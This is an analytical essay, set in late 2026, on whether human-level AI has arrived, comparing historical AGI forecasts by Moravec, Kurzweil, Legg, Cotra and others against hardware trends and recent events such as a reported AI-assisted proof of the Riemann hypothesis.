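In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. Armstrong and Sotala had used this problem to show that insight is hard to predict. According to Inc. Russia, the first version of the proof ran to more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. A week after the announcement, Andrew Sutherland of MIT finished a series of independent technical checks, and all the main ones succeeded. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize, had not yet recognised the proof. The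 blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic later used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines. If the proof stands, it is hard to argue that machines contribute no insight, but it doesn't show how much of the insight was Alpöge's.

Some industry leaders think AI has crossed the threshold. After Astra's release in September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. In November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed that AI was now smarter than the best scientists in most cases. The Bulgarian news site Dir.bg reported that he gave no specific evidence.

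Elon Musk went further and declared that the Riemann proof showed superintelligence had arrived. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate* (2026), the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself under all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive with 20 hours of practice, and that robots could not come close to what an eight-year-old does untrained. His examples are strong evidence against a claim of general competence, but weaker evidence against a claim limited to intellectual work, because they mostly involve physical skills.

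The answer therefore depends on whose test one uses.

| Forecaster | What counts as arrival | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing | An average judge is right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes | Met |
| Solomonoff | Nearly human problem solving in fields such as mathematics, science and industry | Arguably met |
| Legg | Roughly human-level AI | Disputed, and Legg still expects it in the future |
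| Kurzweil | A pass under the rules of the Kapor bet | No official pass |
| Moravec | Robots with most human abilities | Not met |
| Bostrom | An intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field | Not met, though Musk disagrees |
| Cotra | AI that could speed up world economic growth about tenfold | Not met |

The claim that AI matches people across intellectual work seems best described as disputed. Nobody has shown that one system can do the full range of that work, but several obvious counterexamples have stopped applying within a year.

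### What forecasters expect now

Inc. Russia reports that Legg, now Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% in November. His date has hardly changed since 2009, when his mean estimate was also 2028.

That month, the AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed AI forecasts, also moved its dates earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz disagrees with the group and puts the chance of AI that fully automates AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, which implies that the group puts it at 50% or more. Metaculus (2022) has a separate question on a long, informed, adversarial Turing test. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

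| Forecaster | What they expect | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that fully automates AI research | 2027, apparently with at least even odds |
| Legg, November 2026 | AGI | 65% by 2028 |
| Kurzweil, 2024 | A pass in a strict Turing test | 2029 |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | A pass in a long, informed, adversarial Turing test | Median of May 2029 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

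Different definitions explain part of the 23-year spread. An AI could automate AI research, where a computer can often check the result, long before it outperformed nearly all lawyers, teachers and managers. The expert panel also answered before Astra's release and the Riemann proof. Mowshowitz thinks some people now revising their dates are overreacting, but he considers it clearly wrong to treat the chance of superintelligence in 2027 as insignificant.

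### The scoreboard

The hardware column below uses each forecaster's own brain estimate and price threshold where the record gives them.

| Forecast | Hardware date | Arrival date | Software lag | Did the hardware come on time? | Arrival in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1970 | None separate | 1983–2003 | None, if components are enough | No speed to check | Failed |
| Moravec, 1976–78 | 1986–88 | 1986–88 | None | No, it cost far too much | Failed |
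| Solomonoff, 1985 | 1998 (implied) | 1996–2050 | −2 to 52 years | No speed to check | Disputed on his test, otherwise open |
| Waltz, 1988 | 2017 | About 2037 | 20 years | No speed to check | Not yet due |
| Moravec, 1988 | About 2030 | 2030–2038 | 0 to 8 years | Early, by 2017 | Not yet due |
| Moravec, 1997 | Before 2030 | By about 2048 | Up to about 20 years | Yes, in 2020 at 16 bits | Not yet due |
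| Bostrom, 1997 | 2004–2024 | By 2033 | At most 9 to 29 years | Yes | Not yet due |
| Moravec, 1999 | About 2030 | 2040 | About 10 years | Yes, in 2020 at 16 bits | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil, 1999 and 2005 | About 2020 | 2029 | 9 years | No, perhaps in 2039 | Not yet due |
| Legg, 2009 | 2009 or 2020 | 2025 (most likely), 2028 (mean) | 16–19 or 5–8 years | Yes, or two years late | Disputed, and his range runs to 2036 |
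| Hutter, 2012 | None given | Not much later than the 2030s | Short | No date to check | Not yet due |
| Sutton, 2015 | About 2030 (implied) | Even chance by 2040 | Even chance of 10 years or less | No speed to check | Not yet due |
| Cotra, 2020 | About 2020, at $100,000 | About 2050 (model median 2052) | About 30 years | Yes | Not yet due |
| Cotra, 2022 | About 2020, at $100,000 | About 2040 | About 20 years | Yes | Not yet due |

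Three other forecasts on AI Impacts' list have failed, though the list gives no lag for them. Vinge expected human-level AI before 2023. In 1996 Yudkowsky, who later criticized this method, extrapolated hardware trends to predict a singularity in 2021. Peter Voss predicted in 2007 that AI would take less than ten years, because he thought other researchers were overlooking shortcuts.

Several of the failed forecasts left little or no separate time for software, which seems to count against a zero lag. But forecasters who expect no delay naturally choose early dates, and most of the forecasts with long lags can't be tested yet.

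The forecasts could also turn out to be too late. If Astra counts as human-level AI, Kurzweil's date was three years too late, Waltz's was 11 years too late, and the one in Moravec's 1999 book was 14 years too late. Legg would be the most accurate forecaster in the table, since his most likely year was one year too early and his mean was two years too late.

### Cotra's demanding definition

Cotra's date may look worse than it is. Her definition requires AI to match the Industrial Revolution by making the world economy grow about ten times faster, at 20% to 30% a year instead of today's 2% to 3%. At that rate, the economy would more than double in four years. Many economists would find even 6% growth implausible this century.

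Someone could accept that AI will match people at intellectual work within a few years and still reasonably expect that kind of growth only in the 2040s or 2050s. Factories, power stations and laboratories take time to build, and AI that can prove theorems might still need much better robots to produce such growth. Alexander judged Cotra's median to be about twenty years too late, but he was comparing it with current expectations for AGI, which is an easier target.

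Slow adoption is a weaker defence, because Cotra's definition assumes that people use the software wherever it would be profitable. Her date is when the software could transform the economy, even if companies hesitate to buy it and growth figures have not yet changed. She has also moved her own median to 2040.

### The lag so far

How long ago brain-scale hardware arrived depends heavily on which machine one counts. The table below measures from the fastest supercomputer and from a single graphics card under $1,000 at 16-bit precision. Future dates assume that computing per dollar doubles every 2.6 years.

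| Brain estimate | First supercomputer | Lag to 2026 | First card under $1,000 | Lag to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ operations per second | 2005 | 21 years | 2020 | 6 years |
| 10¹⁵ | 2008 | 18 years | About 2030 | −4 years |
| 10¹⁶ | 2011 | 15 years | About 2039 | −13 years |
| 10¹⁸ | 2022 | 4 years | About 2056 | −30 years |

These lags are final if human-level AI arrived in 2026. If it hasn't arrived yet, they are minimums, and each grows by a year for every year until it does.

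Moravec's claim that software keeps pace with hardware looks quite good with his own brain estimate and price, since six years is a short delay after half a century of forecasting. Counted from a supercomputer that matched the same brain estimate, software is at least 21 years behind. A twenty-year allowance like Waltz's would have run out in 2025 if it began with that supercomputer, but would last until 2040 if it began with the $1,000 card. Kurzweil's nine years ran out in 2020 if counted from a supercomputer at his level of 10¹⁶, but have not begun if counted from a $1,000 machine at that level.

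Neither starting point is ideal. Companies train and run their best models on machines that cost far more than $1,000, so Moravec was wrong to think that nobody would pay for anything bigger. But AI researchers could not take over the world's fastest computer in 2005, so they spent part of those 21 years waiting for access or money. Grace's threshold of $1 million is a reasonable compromise. By 2017, that was enough to buy graphics cards capable of 10¹⁴, 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ operations per second, so the lag is at least nine years for all three.

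### How the software came

A forecaster can be right about the date and wrong about what would produce the software. Turing, by contrast, greatly underestimated how much storage a thinking machine would need but came closer on the method, since he preferred teaching a machine to programming it by hand. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models that passed Jones and Bergen's test, has 405 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up 6.5 trillion bits, about 6,500 times what Turing thought would be enough. At the rate he assumed, his sixty programmers would have needed roughly 300,000 years to enter them by hand.

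Good's neural network that learns the meanings of words also resembles a language model, though he was wrong about when it would come.

Moravec was right that faster computers would let learning replace much of the programming. He expected robots to gather the experience needed for learning, and expected only the last generation of them to reason. But developers trained models on text that people had already written, and the models learned to reason about mathematics before robots could do ordinary housework. Using existing text avoided much of the data gathering that he had expected a robot industry to pay for. It may also explain why the robots he predicted are late even though the hardware was not.

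Solomonoff expected a general theory of intelligence to come first. Developers have built models that solve hard problems without agreeing on any such theory, so it doesn't seem to have been the bottleneck. The lack of ideas that McCarthy pointed to is a more plausible one. The transformer was a new idea, but its advantage grows with the amount of computation, which fits poorly with McCarthy's belief that the computers of the 1970s were fast enough.

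Reverse engineering of the brain, which Kurzweil relied on and Bostrom expected to supply the learning rules, seems to have contributed very little to language models. The brain did inspire the first artificial neurons, but in the 1940s, long before the scanners whose progress Kurzweil plotted. Developers train the models with backpropagation, not with learning rules taken from neuroscience. "Attention Is All You Need", the Google paper that introduced the transformer, recommends it because it translated better and trained faster, not because it resembled the cortex. No part of a language model copies any of Kurzweil's several hundred brain regions.

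Legg expected neuroscience to explain learning from reward, which developers use to improve models, but AI research helped to explain how it works in the brain. Sutton described temporal difference learning in the 1980s, before neuroscientists found signs of it in the brain.

The rest of Legg's plan has held up better. Large neural networks trained on text could fairly count as the cortex substitute he expected by about 2020, although deep belief networks fell out of use. At the end of 2011 he also predicted a "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could chat, play video games and control a robot arm, came close in 2022, about three years later than he predicted.

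Cotra's model is the only one in the table built around the method companies have used. She deserves less credit for this than an earlier forecaster would, because by 2020 she could already see it working.

If a computer wins the bet for Kurzweil in 2029, his date will have been right for reasons he did not give. His $1,000 brain-scale hardware is not due until about 2039, so the lag would be minus ten years instead of the nine he estimated. He could fairly answer that he always allowed for other routes, and that growth in computing drove progress in AI as he had said it would. That would support his general confidence in computing, but not his nine-year estimate.

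A single correct date would also be weak evidence that its author knew how to forecast. The forecasts still open have central dates that include 2025, 2028, 2029, 2033, 2037, 2040, 2048 and 2052. If human-level AI arrives in any year from 2025 to 2052, at least one of these dates will be within four years of its arrival.
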